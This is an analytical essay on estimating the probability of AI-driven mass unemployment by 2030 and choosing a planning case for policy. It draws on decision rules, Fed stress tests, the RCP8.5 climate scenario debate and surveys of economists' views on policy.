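Forecasters who start from past data tend to treat the worst past case as the worst possible one. As of March 2020, the largest one-month rise in US unemployment since 1948 was 1.3 points, in October 1949. In April 2020 the rate rose by 10.4 points. No forecaster working from past monthly changes would have given that a meaningful probability, because the data didn't include its cause, a government-ordered shutdown. Briggs's 9 percent has the same problem because it applies the effects of past technologies to AI. If AI can also do the new work that displaced people would otherwise move into, its effects would be larger.

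Combining forecasts can hide the views of people who expect trouble. Suppose nine forecasters put the chance of 10 percent unemployment at 2 percent and a tenth puts it at 40 percent. The median is 2 percent and the mean is 5.8 percent. Karger and colleagues used medians for their main results and cite evidence that this may be more accurate because it filters out careless answers. However, a median also filters out a dissenter who is right. For economic growth up to 2030 under rapid AI progress, the median of their economists' 90th-percentile forecasts was 5.5 percent a year, but pooling the economists' full distributions raised the 90th percentile to 6.4 percent.

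The pooled distributions also cap growth forecasts at 10 percent so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the variance. For AI specialists under rapid progress, the 90th percentile is at that cap, and some specialists forecast growth well above it. The cap is reasonable for describing typical disagreement, but it removes information about the tail. A similar cap on unemployment forecasts would make a standard deviation like 2.5 too small.

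Leaving feedback from lost spending out of a model also shrinks the tail. Suppose every point of unemployment that automation causes reduces spending enough to cause another *f* points, which in turn cause more. The total rise is

initial rise ÷ (1 − *f*).

If *f* is 0.3, an illustrative value, the slow version of Goldman's displacement adds 0.5 points to unemployment instead of 0.3, which hardly anyone would notice. The fast version adds 6.4 points instead of 4.5, raising unemployment from 4.0 to 10.4 percent. Feedback can therefore have little effect on the central case and still push unemployment above 10 percent in the bad case.

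Citrini's memo describes "a feedback loop with no natural brake". In the formula, that means an *f* of 1 or more, which gives a total with no limit. Flight's arguments, and the fact that past slumps have ended, are good reasons to think *f* is below 1, but they don't show that it is zero, the value assumed in a model without demand feedback.

Finally, a probability calculated inside a model ignores the chance that the model is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about risks with very low probabilities. If a model gives 3 percent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure in that case would be 20 percent, the estimate should be

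0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 percent.

The smaller the model's answer, the more this correction matters.

### Weitzman and fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman made a much stronger case for taking tails seriously in a 2009 paper on climate change. A curve has a thin tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks at least exponentially, as it does for a normal curve, and a fat tail if it shrinks more slowly, for example in proportion to 1 ÷ *x*⁴.

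Weitzman's argument starts from the fact that nobody knows the true spread of outcomes and must estimate it from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data turns a normal curve into a Student's t curve, which has a fat tail. He then assumed that an extra dollar becomes more and more valuable, without limit, as people's consumption approaches zero. If *y* is the growth of consumption (in logarithms) and η measures how strongly people dislike being poor, the value today of a dollar saved for the future is proportional to the average of

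e^(−η*y*).

This average is finite with a normal curve for *y* but infinite with a t curve, because as outcomes become more ruinous, their probability falls more slowly than their harm grows. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this holds only under special conditions. It requires that welfare can fall without limit, yet people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards. The same reasoning would also require unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes and every other conceivable catastrophe. Robert Pindyck added that once welfare losses have a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much precaution as a fat-tailed one, depending on the rest of the distribution. Weitzman accepted that some limit was needed in practice,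 but argued that the result would then depend heavily on where economists set it.

The argument about estimating the spread applies to the unemployment rate, but the infinite result doesn't, because the rate can't exceed 100 percent. A t curve's "degrees of freedom" fall as the data behind the spread get scarcer, and with only three episodes of 10 percent unemployment since 1948, four isn't an absurd choice. In the table above, that curve gives the same 2.5 percent chance of passing 10 percent as a normal curve does, but more than sixty times the chance of passing 15. Fat tails therefore make little difference to a forecast for Amodei's lower figure, but they matter for a forecast of 20 percent unemployment. Using a fat-tailed curve is still an assumption, since no data could show whether the tail of AI's effects on jobs is fat.

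### Checking a stated tail probability

These checks work on any figure for the chance of mass unemployment, including the 3 to 11 percent above.

1. Pin down the event. "Above 10 percent in 2030", "above 10 percent at some point by 2030" and "above 10 percent because of AI" have different probabilities.
2. Compare it with the base rate. The record alone suggests about an 8 percent chance that unemployment will average 10 percent over three months by May 2030, from any cause. A lower figure for the same event needs a reason to think slumps have become rarer.
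3. Convert it into people. Getting from 4 to 10 percent with year-long searches takes about 10 million displaced workers a year, unless lost spending does part of the job. Ask what would make firms move that fast.
4. If the number rests on a story, count the steps, judge each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and add the other routes to the same outcome.
5. If it rests on a survey, find out whether the researchers took medians or capped the answers. Then recalculate with a skewed curve. If 2.5 percent becomes 5, the honest answer is a range.
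6. If it rests on a model, look for missing feedback, then mix in the chance that the model is wrong. A stated probability of 0.1 percent for an event like this mostly measures confidence in the model.

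## Choosing which case to plan for

A government that accepts that the chance of double-digit unemployment in 2030 is between 3 and 11 percent still needs to know two things before it can decide what to do: what preparing would cost, and how much harm the preparations would prevent if unemployment did rise that high. The future it prepares for, its planning case, need not be the one it thinks most likely.

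The table below compares three policies. Doing little means leaving taxes and benefits as they are. Standby measures are laws passed in advance that take effect automatically, such as one that extends benefits once unemployment crosses a set level. A full redesign rebuilds taxes and benefits now, for an economy with much less paid work. The losses are invented for illustration. They are percentages of GDP and include the cost of the policy itself.

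| | Mild (60%) | Middling (30%) | Extreme (10%) | Expected loss | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 10 | 7 |
| Standby measures | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.86 | 5 | 2 |
| Full redesign now | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each policy is the cheapest in one of the three outcomes, so the government can't rule any of them out at the start. There are four well-known rules for choosing a policy.

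A government that plans for the most likely case looks only at the mild outcome and does little. One that minimises expected loss multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results. Standby measures then come out cheapest:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.86 percent of GDP.

A government that guards against the worst case compares only each policy's largest possible loss, a rule decision theorists call maximin. It chooses the redesign, whose loss never exceeds 3.

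The remaining rule is minimax regret, which people usually trace to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage. A policy's regret is the difference between its cost and the cost of the cheapest policy in the outcome that occurs. In the extreme outcome, doing little costs 10 and the redesign costs 3, so doing little has a regret of 7. Standby measures have regrets of 0.3, 0 and 2 across the three outcomes, and the redesign has regrets of 3, 2.4 and 0. The government picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is standby.

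### What each rule needs, and how it fails

Planning for the most likely case requires knowing only which outcome has the highest probability, but it ignores everything else. If the chances were 40, 25 and 35 percent, the government would still do little, at an expected loss of 3.75 percent of GDP, which is more than either alternative. It would do the same if the extreme loss were 50 percent of GDP instead of 10. The most likely outcome also depends on how a forecaster groups the possibilities, so splitting the mild one into three equally likely versions would be enough to switch the government to standby.

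This rule reflects a habit of settling on one account of the world when the data fit several, which the economist Charles Manski has criticised for decades. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he notes that scientists often defend their choice as the simplest theory. He knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true or that choosing one leads to better decisions.

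Minimising expected loss uses all the information in the table, but it requires a probability for every outcome. For AI and jobs, those probabilities are partly guesswork. Manski uses "ambiguity" for situations in which a decision maker can list the possible outcomes but can't credibly put probabilities on them.

Expected loss also treats a loss of 10 percent of GDP as ten times as bad as a loss of 1 percent. Most people would call it worse than that, since people lose their homes and careers in losses that large. If harm grows with the square of the loss, standby is still the best choice when the extreme outcome has a 10 percent chance, but the redesign becomes better than standby when that chance reaches about 36 percent, rather than the 57 percent required if harm is proportional to the loss.

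The main fault of the worst-case rule is that it ignores probabilities. Under this rule, the government would choose the redesign, and pay 3 percent of GDP for it, even if the extreme outcome had a one-in-a-million chance.

Planning for the worst case can mean never changing policy, rather than doing more. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well an existing policy works and learns from a vote how many people would do better under a new one, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. Since the people who lose might lose everything, the worst possible result of the new policy is always below the known result of the old one. A worst-case planner therefore keeps the old policy, however many people vote for the new one. A planner who minimises regret adopts the new policy once the share in favour is larger than average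 welfare under the old policy (on a scale from 0 to 1).

Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities either, and it avoids the most extreme choices that worst-case planning can produce. Its weakness is that adding an option the government rejects can change which of the others it chooses. Suppose the government considers banning AI from offices, which would cost 8 percent of GDP in the mild and middling outcomes and 1 percent in the extreme one. The ban is now the cheapest policy in the extreme outcome, so every other policy's regret there rises by 2. Standby's greatest regret goes from 2 to 4, while the redesign's stays at 3. The government rejects the ban, whose greatest regret is 8, but it switches from standby to the redesign.

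*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that this kind of failure is very widespread when planners minimise regret. The failure can't happen if some existing option is at least as good as the new one in every outcome. A lobbyist wanting to exploit the rule would therefore need a proposal that looks best in one outcome and terrible in the others, which isn't hard to invent.

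Three of the four rules judge each policy by a single column. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) explains that the best-estimate, worst-case and regret rules each evaluate a policy at one point in the range of possibilities, and only expected loss uses the whole range. In the paper's worked example, as here, the worst-case and regret rules favour different policies.

Expected loss seems to me the best rule to start from, because a government has to write down what it believes in order to use it. But following the rule blindly seems wrong to me.

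Manski thinks that when no policy beats the others in every outcome, nobody can prove that a choice is optimal, only that it is reasonable.

He also points out that a planner may be able to split the population between policies, so that no single mistake affects everyone. In the example, the government could put 36 percent of the country under the redesign and leave the rest on standby, perhaps by letting some states go first. This would reduce the greatest possible regret from 2 to about 1.3. The calculation assumes that costs and benefits scale with the number of people covered, which is doubtful for a policy like a national tax.

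### When the probability matters

Keep the mild outcome twice as likely as the middling one, and let *p* be the chance of the extreme outcome. The expected losses are then:

- doing little: 0.33 × (1 − *p*) + 10*p*
- standby measures: 0.4 × (1 − *p*) + 5*p*
- full redesign: 3

Standby is better than doing little once *p* passes about 1.3 percent, and the redesign is better than standby only above about 57 percent. A forecaster who puts the extreme outcome at 5 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent should therefore both choose standby, as should anyone within the range of 3 to 11 percent.

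That conclusion depends on the invented losses, and fairly small changes to them overturn it:

| Change to the losses or odds | Standby beats doing little above | Redesign beats standby above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 57% |
| Standby costs 1 in the mild outcome, not 0.3 | 9.6% | 52% |
| Standby loses 9 in the extreme outcome, not 5 | 6.3% | 30% |
| Redesign costs 1 in every outcome, not 3 | 1.3% | 13% |
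| Extreme losses are 30 and 15, not 10 and 5 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Middling outcome is as likely as the mild one | 0% | 56% |

In the four rows that change a loss, a forecaster who gives the extreme case a 5 percent chance would choose differently from one who gives it 20 percent. If standby measures are expensive to keep ready, or don't work well in a real crisis, the first forecaster should do little and the second should pay for standby measures. If a redesign is cheap, or the extreme outcome is much worse than assumed, the first should choose standby measures and the second should choose the redesign.

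The last row shows that standby measures may be worthwhile even without the extreme outcome. When the middling outcome is nearly as likely as the mild one, the measures reduce ordinary disruption enough to justify their cost.

The best choice also depends on which options a government considers. If it thinks it can only do little or redesign everything, redesigning becomes the better choice once the chance of the extreme outcome passes 28 percent, and people whose estimates fall on either side of that figure have good reason to argue. Adding standby measures as a cheap middle option removes most of the disagreement, so their cost and effectiveness deserve at least as much debate as the probability of mass unemployment.

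### How other planners choose

For each of the most serious threats to the country, listed in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), officials prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under internal instructions published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) states that such scenarios are not predictions.

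This is the worst-case rule with the most unlikely extremes left out, which avoids spending 3 percent of GDP on a one-in-a-million event. Officials score likelihood separately, putting each risk in one of five bands, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, usually over five years. For a new pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill and put the chance at 5 to 25 percent. An estimate of 3 to 11 percent for mass unemployment would fall partly in that band and partly in the one below it.

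If a government spent 0.3 percent of GDP on standby measures for each of the register's 95 entries, the total would be 28.5 percent of GDP. The UK government partly avoids this cost by preparing for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. The same reasoning favours job-loss measures that would also help in an ordinary recession.

The government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately because the method behind its risk register suits sudden emergencies. Treating AI as a chronic risk fits job losses spread over ten years, but it fits less well if a recession squeezes them into two.

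Planners still have to judge which scenarios are plausible, and if they plan for only one, it may be the wrong one. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 inquiry, concluded in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. She recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios.

US bank regulators already plan for 10 percent unemployment. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would test 32 large banks against a severe global recession in which unemployment rises nearly 5.5 points to a peak of 10 percent. It said its scenarios "are not forecasts". According to its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, the test is meant to help ensure that banks can keep lending in a severe recession, and the results help set how much capital each bank must hold.

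The regulators publish a baseline scenario alongside the severe one, which makes it hard to mistake the severe case for the expected one. In the *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test (DFAST) Baseline and Severely Adverse Scenarios* (2026), baseline unemployment rises to 4.6 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements even in the severe scenario, where house prices fall 30 percent and commercial property prices fall 39 percent.

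Those results are only partly reassuring about AI. In the test, output falls along with employment, but AI might raise unemployment without reducing output. If well-paid office workers lost their jobs, losses could also spread to loans that hold up in an ordinary recession. The test's peak unemployment rate of 10 percent is also well below the rate in April 2020.

### How an extreme scenario became "business as usual"

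Climate researchers have long argued about the effects of confusing a planning case with a forecast. The argument concerns RCP8.5, a 2011 scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the gases would trap by 2100. In the scenario, global carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by then. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, projected in 2013 that this would warm the planet by about 4.3°C by the end of the century.

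RCP8.5's designers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy. Many research papers nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without further action. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

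"90th percentile" doesn't mean that the scenario had a 10 percent chance of coming true. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that researchers never designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely, so counting them doesn't give a probability. Similarly, the extreme AI scenario doesn't have a one-in-three chance just because it is one of three that Korinek and colleagues published.

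In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The replies came quickly:

- Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that a recent newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on a similar piece by Hausfather.
- Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought that doing so was not very substantive.
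- *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario itself. Total historical emissions were within 1 percent of it, and it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

The defence based on cumulative emissions is weaker than it sounds, because two paths that matched for years will have similar totals for a while after they diverge. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Their growth has since flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium scenario, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*.

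In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios that will feed into the next IPCC reports, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. They asked for the new high scenario to be "as high as plausible", but acknowledged that plausibility is a subjective judgement and gave no probabilities. The replacement is already being debated. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic, examines whether it is still too high.

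The mislabelling gave opponents of climate policy an easy target. In May 2026, President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, but McSweeney and colleagues point out that it had not. The mislabelling also exaggerates what policy has achieved. Expected warming in 2100 is now about 2.8°C, which is 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues think the fair comparison is the average scenario without climate policy, which makes the improvement about 0.7°C.

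The temperatures people associated with the retired scenario are still possible. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of 4°C or more of warming by 2100 at about 2 percent even with medium emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. Planners who build sea walls to last a century can still use a case like that, but they shouldn't use it to estimate average damage.

### Waiting, and preparing for what never comes

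Strong action and restraint both have drawbacks. Manski gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness. Aggressive treatment does more to prevent the illness or make it milder, while monitoring avoids the side effects. In practice, the government can start with one policy and switch when it learns more, though the discussion so far has assumed that it chooses only once.

Suppose the government starts with standby measures and moves to the redesign if signs of the extreme outcome appear. Because the redesign comes late, the loss in that outcome is 4 instead of 3. The expected loss is

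0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.76,

which is better than staying on standby throughout (0.86). A government that did little, watched closely and then rushed through a redesign at a loss of 6 would expect to lose 0.9. Waiting is therefore a respectable policy, provided the warning comes in time. If it comes too late to act on, the expected loss from doing little goes back to 1.3, while standby's goes back only to 0.86.

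The warning may come too late. The fast and slow paths of AI automation look much alike in their early years, a recession could compress the job losses into months, and legislatures can take years to rewrite a tax system. Standby measures are valuable mainly because legislators settle the debate over them before an emergency.

The choice also depends on how easily a government can undo a policy. If it could recover half the cost of the redesign whenever the outcome turned out not to be extreme, the redesign would beat standby once the chance of the extreme outcome exceeded 35 percent, rather than 57 percent. Benefits are hard to withdraw once people rely on them, so full recovery is unlikely. But the harm from inaction can also be hard to undo, as it was in the American districts that lost factories to Chinese imports.

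Most preparations for unlikely events go unused, and they can be expensive. For the United States, 0.3 percent of GDP is close to 100 billion dollars, and in the example there is a 60 percent chance that the spending proves unnecessary. That wouldn't make it a mistake, but the government could have spent the money on something else. A false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the next warning.

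The United States had such a case in 1976, after soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu strain that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford backed vaccinating the whole population, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated within about ten weeks. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme after several hundred vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Officials could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the disease spread.

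## How the planning case changes the policy debate

Governments can also split their policy on AI job losses into measures they prepare now and measures they carry out only if needed. The split depends on the planning case. A government expecting 5 percent unemployment will mostly want to help people change jobs. One preparing for 12 percent also has to work out how to support people if there aren't enough jobs, and who will pay for it.

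### Which measures go with which case

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which groups proposals from outside economists and researchers by the severity of disruption they are meant to address. The company did not endorse the proposals.

| Severity | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Nearly any outcome, including a mild one | Grants for workplace training, tax breaks for employers who keep and retrain staff, fewer corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for AI infrastructure |
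| Moderate | Help for displaced workers modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, taxes on computing power or on the text that AI models generate |
| Fast and severe | A national fund that owns stakes in AI, a value-added tax, other new taxes suited to an economy in which AI earns much of the income |

Retraining suits the mild case because it can shorten the job search. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, paid for training and extended their benefits. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied it in 2024 by comparing workers on either side of an eligibility cut-off. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the results, the programme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters (nearly four months), raised participants' total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself.

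If AI displaced 9 percent of workers within two years and retraining cut their job searches from twelve months to about eight, unemployment would rise by 3.1 percentage points instead of 4.5. This estimate is optimistic, because a retrained worker may take a job that someone else would have filled, and this matters more when millions of people are applying for too few jobs. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr calls the record of serious efforts to help workers through such changes "not encouraging".

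In most US states, unemployment benefits last at most 26 weeks, so they run out before a year-long job search ends. Applicants also need a recent work history, so a graduate whom nobody has hired gets nothing, even though the damage seems to have started with graduates.

Legislators could extend benefits automatically once unemployment passes a set level, but they would have to choose the trigger carefully, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If ten million people lost their jobs and all of them stopped looking, a 7 percent unemployment trigger would not extend benefits. A trigger based on the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work would still extend them if the losses fell mainly on that group, and the ageing of the population would hardly affect that measure.

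The severe case raises the question of who pays. Here is what Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios imply for incomes in 2030, taking the economy's output without AI as 100:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 101.6 | 108.3 | 132.4 |
| Workers' income | 60.0 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| All other income, mostly from capital | 40.0 | 41.2 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

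In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group earn the same as they would have otherwise. A government that relied on taxing wages would collect no extra revenue while having many more people to support. Taxing owners' gains could cover that support. Paying every additional unemployed person half the average wage would cost about 2.5 on this scale, or about 8 percent of the extra 32.6 that goes to owners. This assumes that the tax doesn't drive investment abroad and that owners receive their gains as taxable income. In the modest scenario, the same calculation gives almost no reason to change the tax system.

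Workers' share has already been falling. It held between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, then fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent, presumably because they measure the share differently.

A public fund that owns AI shares would give people part of the gains directly. Karger and colleagues found that economists expect the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75 percent of national wealth in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and 80 percent in 2050, a share last seen in 1939. But a government that buys shares at the market price pays for the gains investors already expect, so it comes out ahead only if AI companies earn more than that. The fund therefore works like insurance that pays off mostly in the extreme case.

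The measures in the bottom row of Anthropic's list take the longest to build, yet grading measures by severity suggests that governments can wait for severe disruption before starting on them. Australia published its plan for a goods and services tax in August 1998 and began collecting the tax in July 2000. The United States has no value-added tax to adapt, so it would probably need longer. If the job losses all happened within two years, they would be over by the time the money came in.

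The list also places faster permits for AI infrastructure, which would help Anthropic, among the policies for nearly any outcome, and taxes on AI use among those for worse outcomes. Amodei was less cautious in a May 2025 Axios interview, where he floated a tax of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models and acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest. Economists object that such taxes make a useful tool more expensive for everybody, including firms that use it to help staff rather than replace them. In the 2026 expert survey, 45.9 percent of economists opposed a tax on computing power.

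### What economists and the public want

Respondents to that survey predicted how each of six policies would affect economic growth and labour force participation on its own, and said whether they supported it. The policies were support for retraining, modernised unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a job guarantee, a tax on computing power, and a "Manhattan Project" for AI costing about $120 billion a year.

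Economists supported retraining most, with 71.8 percent in favour and 19.9 percent against. They split almost evenly on basic income, which 37.4 percent supported and 38.2 percent opposed. Only 13.7 percent supported a job guarantee. Among the public, 47.9 percent supported a basic income and 57.1 percent supported a job guarantee.

The economists did not expect much from retraining, their preferred policy. They thought it would raise labor force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point if AI progress is rapid, or about 2.8 million people. They forecast that participation would be 2.2 points lower with rapid progress than with slow, so retraining would recover less than half of the difference. They gave it a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

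The public's and economists' forecasts are much closer than their policy views. The public gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 59 percent probability, and the economists gave it 61 percent. The median member of each group expected 2.5 percent annual growth and a small decline in participation. But the groups differ by 43 points on a job guarantee, which suggests that forecasts are not the main driver of policy views.

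One likely reason is what people believe a policy does. Economists expected basic income to reduce participation by 2 points, and it was the only policy of the six for which they predicted a large fall. Their forecast has some support from a trial that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund, which gave about a thousand Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The researchers first reported, in 2024, that participation among them fell by 2 points compared with a control group. People can accept that finding and still want a basic income because they care more about security than about how many people work. Others may expect to receive more than they would pay.

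Comparing group averages can't show that forecasts are irrelevant, though, because the averages would hide it if economists who consider rapid progress likely were much more supportive of basic income than those who don't. The headline support figures also aren't split by scenario, so someone who would want a basic income only if AI became very capable, and who sees a 14 percent chance of that, could reasonably have answered "no".

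The case against basic income also depends on the scenario. If employers are short of staff, a 2-point drop in labour force participation causes a real loss of output. If 12 percent of the labour force is looking for work, someone who stops looking makes room for someone else, so the loss is much smaller. An economist could therefore oppose basic income today and support a law that would introduce it once employment had fallen a long way. A single yes-or-no question can't capture that position, and neither can most political arguments about basic income.

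### How the Federal Reserve uses scenarios

In his February speech Barr described three futures. In the first, AI spreads gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and most workers adapt. In the second, very rapid adoption produces a "jobless boom", in which layoffs soar and employers have no use for a large share of people. In the third, shortages of data, electricity or money stall progress, and the main danger is to the financial system instead of the job market.

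Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, presented a similar trio in San Francisco on 16 November, at a conference on productivity and jobs. In his best case, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), workers and owners share the gains widely, growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment. In his second, growth is also high, but automation pushes unemployment above the level that goes with full employment. In the third, investors' hopes for AI fail, share prices fall and the economy slows. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, notes that Warsh spent more time on the dangers than in earlier speeches. (The Federal Reserve now calls AI "super intelligence", because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term.)

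Warsh called these three "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". He added that one could draw many other outcomes, "probably including one that will prove most accurate" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). The scenarios can still help officials work out beforehand what they would do. But without probabilities nobody can calculate an expected loss from them, so they can't settle how much a government should spend on preparing.

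Barr goes further than Warsh on likelihood. In February he thought the evidence fitted gradual adoption best, and his base case was painful but fairly short disruption. He argued for preparing anyway, and repeated this later in the year. According to *Barr* (Campbell, 2026), he said on 29 September that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market but that governments and businesses should be ready. At Yale on 12 November, he said the country should prepare for "serious short-term disruptions", though there had been relatively little displacement so far.

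These statements are consistent because Barr's planning case is different from his most likely case. His reason for separating them is that help for workers takes time to arrange and AI adoption is still at an early stage. His position would be hard to defend if preparing were very expensive, but most of what he recommends (job creation, training, connecting people to new jobs) would also be useful in the gradual case.

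Economists at the San Francisco conference told Warsh that firms, more than the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, and that AI use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). They also thought white-collar workers might suffer something like the shock caused by Chinese imports. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could do very little if the damage were again concentrated in particular places.

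### Why the cause of unemployment matters for interest rates

When people are out of work because spending is weak, which economists call cyclical unemployment, the Federal Reserve lowers interest rates. Cheaper borrowing leads households and firms to spend more, and employers hire to meet the demand. Structural unemployment comes from a mismatch between workers and the available jobs, for example when AI takes over a bookkeeper's work and the vacancies are in nursing. Extra spending does much less for the bookkeeper, and once employers can't find the staff they need, it mostly raises prices.

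A well-known rule of thumb from the economist John Taylor shows how much depends on the distinction. In one version,

interest rate = neutral rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + (*u*\* − *u*),

where the neutral rate is what would prevail after inflation in a balanced economy, *u* is unemployment and *u*\* is the unemployment rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation. Suppose the neutral rate is 1 percent, inflation is 3 percent and unemployment has risen from 4 to 6. If the rise is all cyclical, *u*\* is still 4 and the rule gives

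1 + 3 + 0.5 + (4 − 6) = 2.5 percent.

If it is all structural, *u*\* has risen to 6 and the rule gives 4.5. The Federal Reserve consults rules like this but is not bound by them. Still, any approach that responds to unemployment has the same problem.

If officials mistake structural unemployment for cyclical and keep interest rates low, inflation rises and the bookkeeper is still out of work. If they make the opposite mistake, they leave people jobless whom lower rates would have helped. Barr admits that officials may struggle to tell at the time which kind they are facing, and that both could occur at once in different parts of the labour market.

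Two of Warsh's three scenarios end in higher unemployment, but they call for different responses. If the AI boom collapses, spending falls and lower rates are the standard remedy. If AI displaces workers while the economy grows, lower rates would help much less, and most of the response would have to come from Congress. Output growth should help distinguish the two, since it slows in the first case and speeds up in the second.

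Real episodes would probably combine direct displacement by AI with job losses from weaker spending. In the fast displacement example, AI adds 4.5 points to unemployment and the lost spending of displaced workers adds another 1.9, for a total of 6.4. Lower interest rates could in principle deal with the 1.9 points, but retraining or income support would have to deal with the rest. If a recession set off the layoffs, the two parts would be even harder to tell apart.

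The planning case already affects interest rates, before any mass displacement. Warsh has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow lower rates. Barr doubts that the boom will be a reason to cut, because he expects heavy investment in AI to raise the neutral rate and thinks building data centres could push up prices in the short term. Rugaber reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centres for faster price rises and have signalled support for higher rates.

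### What an official baseline hides

Budget debates usually start from a baseline, a projection of the economy and public finances if laws stay as they are. The important one for the United States comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects labour force participation of 62.2 percent in 2050. The economists in the expert survey expected 58.3 percent. At today's population, the difference is about 11 million people.

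A smaller workforce would pay less tax. The economists' estimate of the labour force is about 6 percent lower than the CBO's, and Social Security and Medicare taxes on wages bring in roughly a third of federal revenue. If average pay were the same, the shortfall from those taxes alone would be about 2 percent of federal revenue every year. More people would also be likely to need support.

The economists also expected faster growth than official forecasters do. At 2.5 percent a year, the economy would be about 22 percent larger in 2050 than at 1.7 percent, a typical long-run official projection. Official forecasts therefore assume more workers and less output than the surveyed economists expect. The extra output might more than make up for the lost payroll taxes, but only if the government taxes whoever earns it. A baseline that leaves out this combination of fewer workers and higher output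 makes new tax bases seem to have little practical importance.

The CBO has good reasons to be conservative. Its projections have to be predictable and neutral between the parties, and a projection that relied on one view of AI would be hard to defend. It also doesn't present the baseline as certain. But members of Congress argue over the central projection, and a single projection makes standby measures hard to judge.

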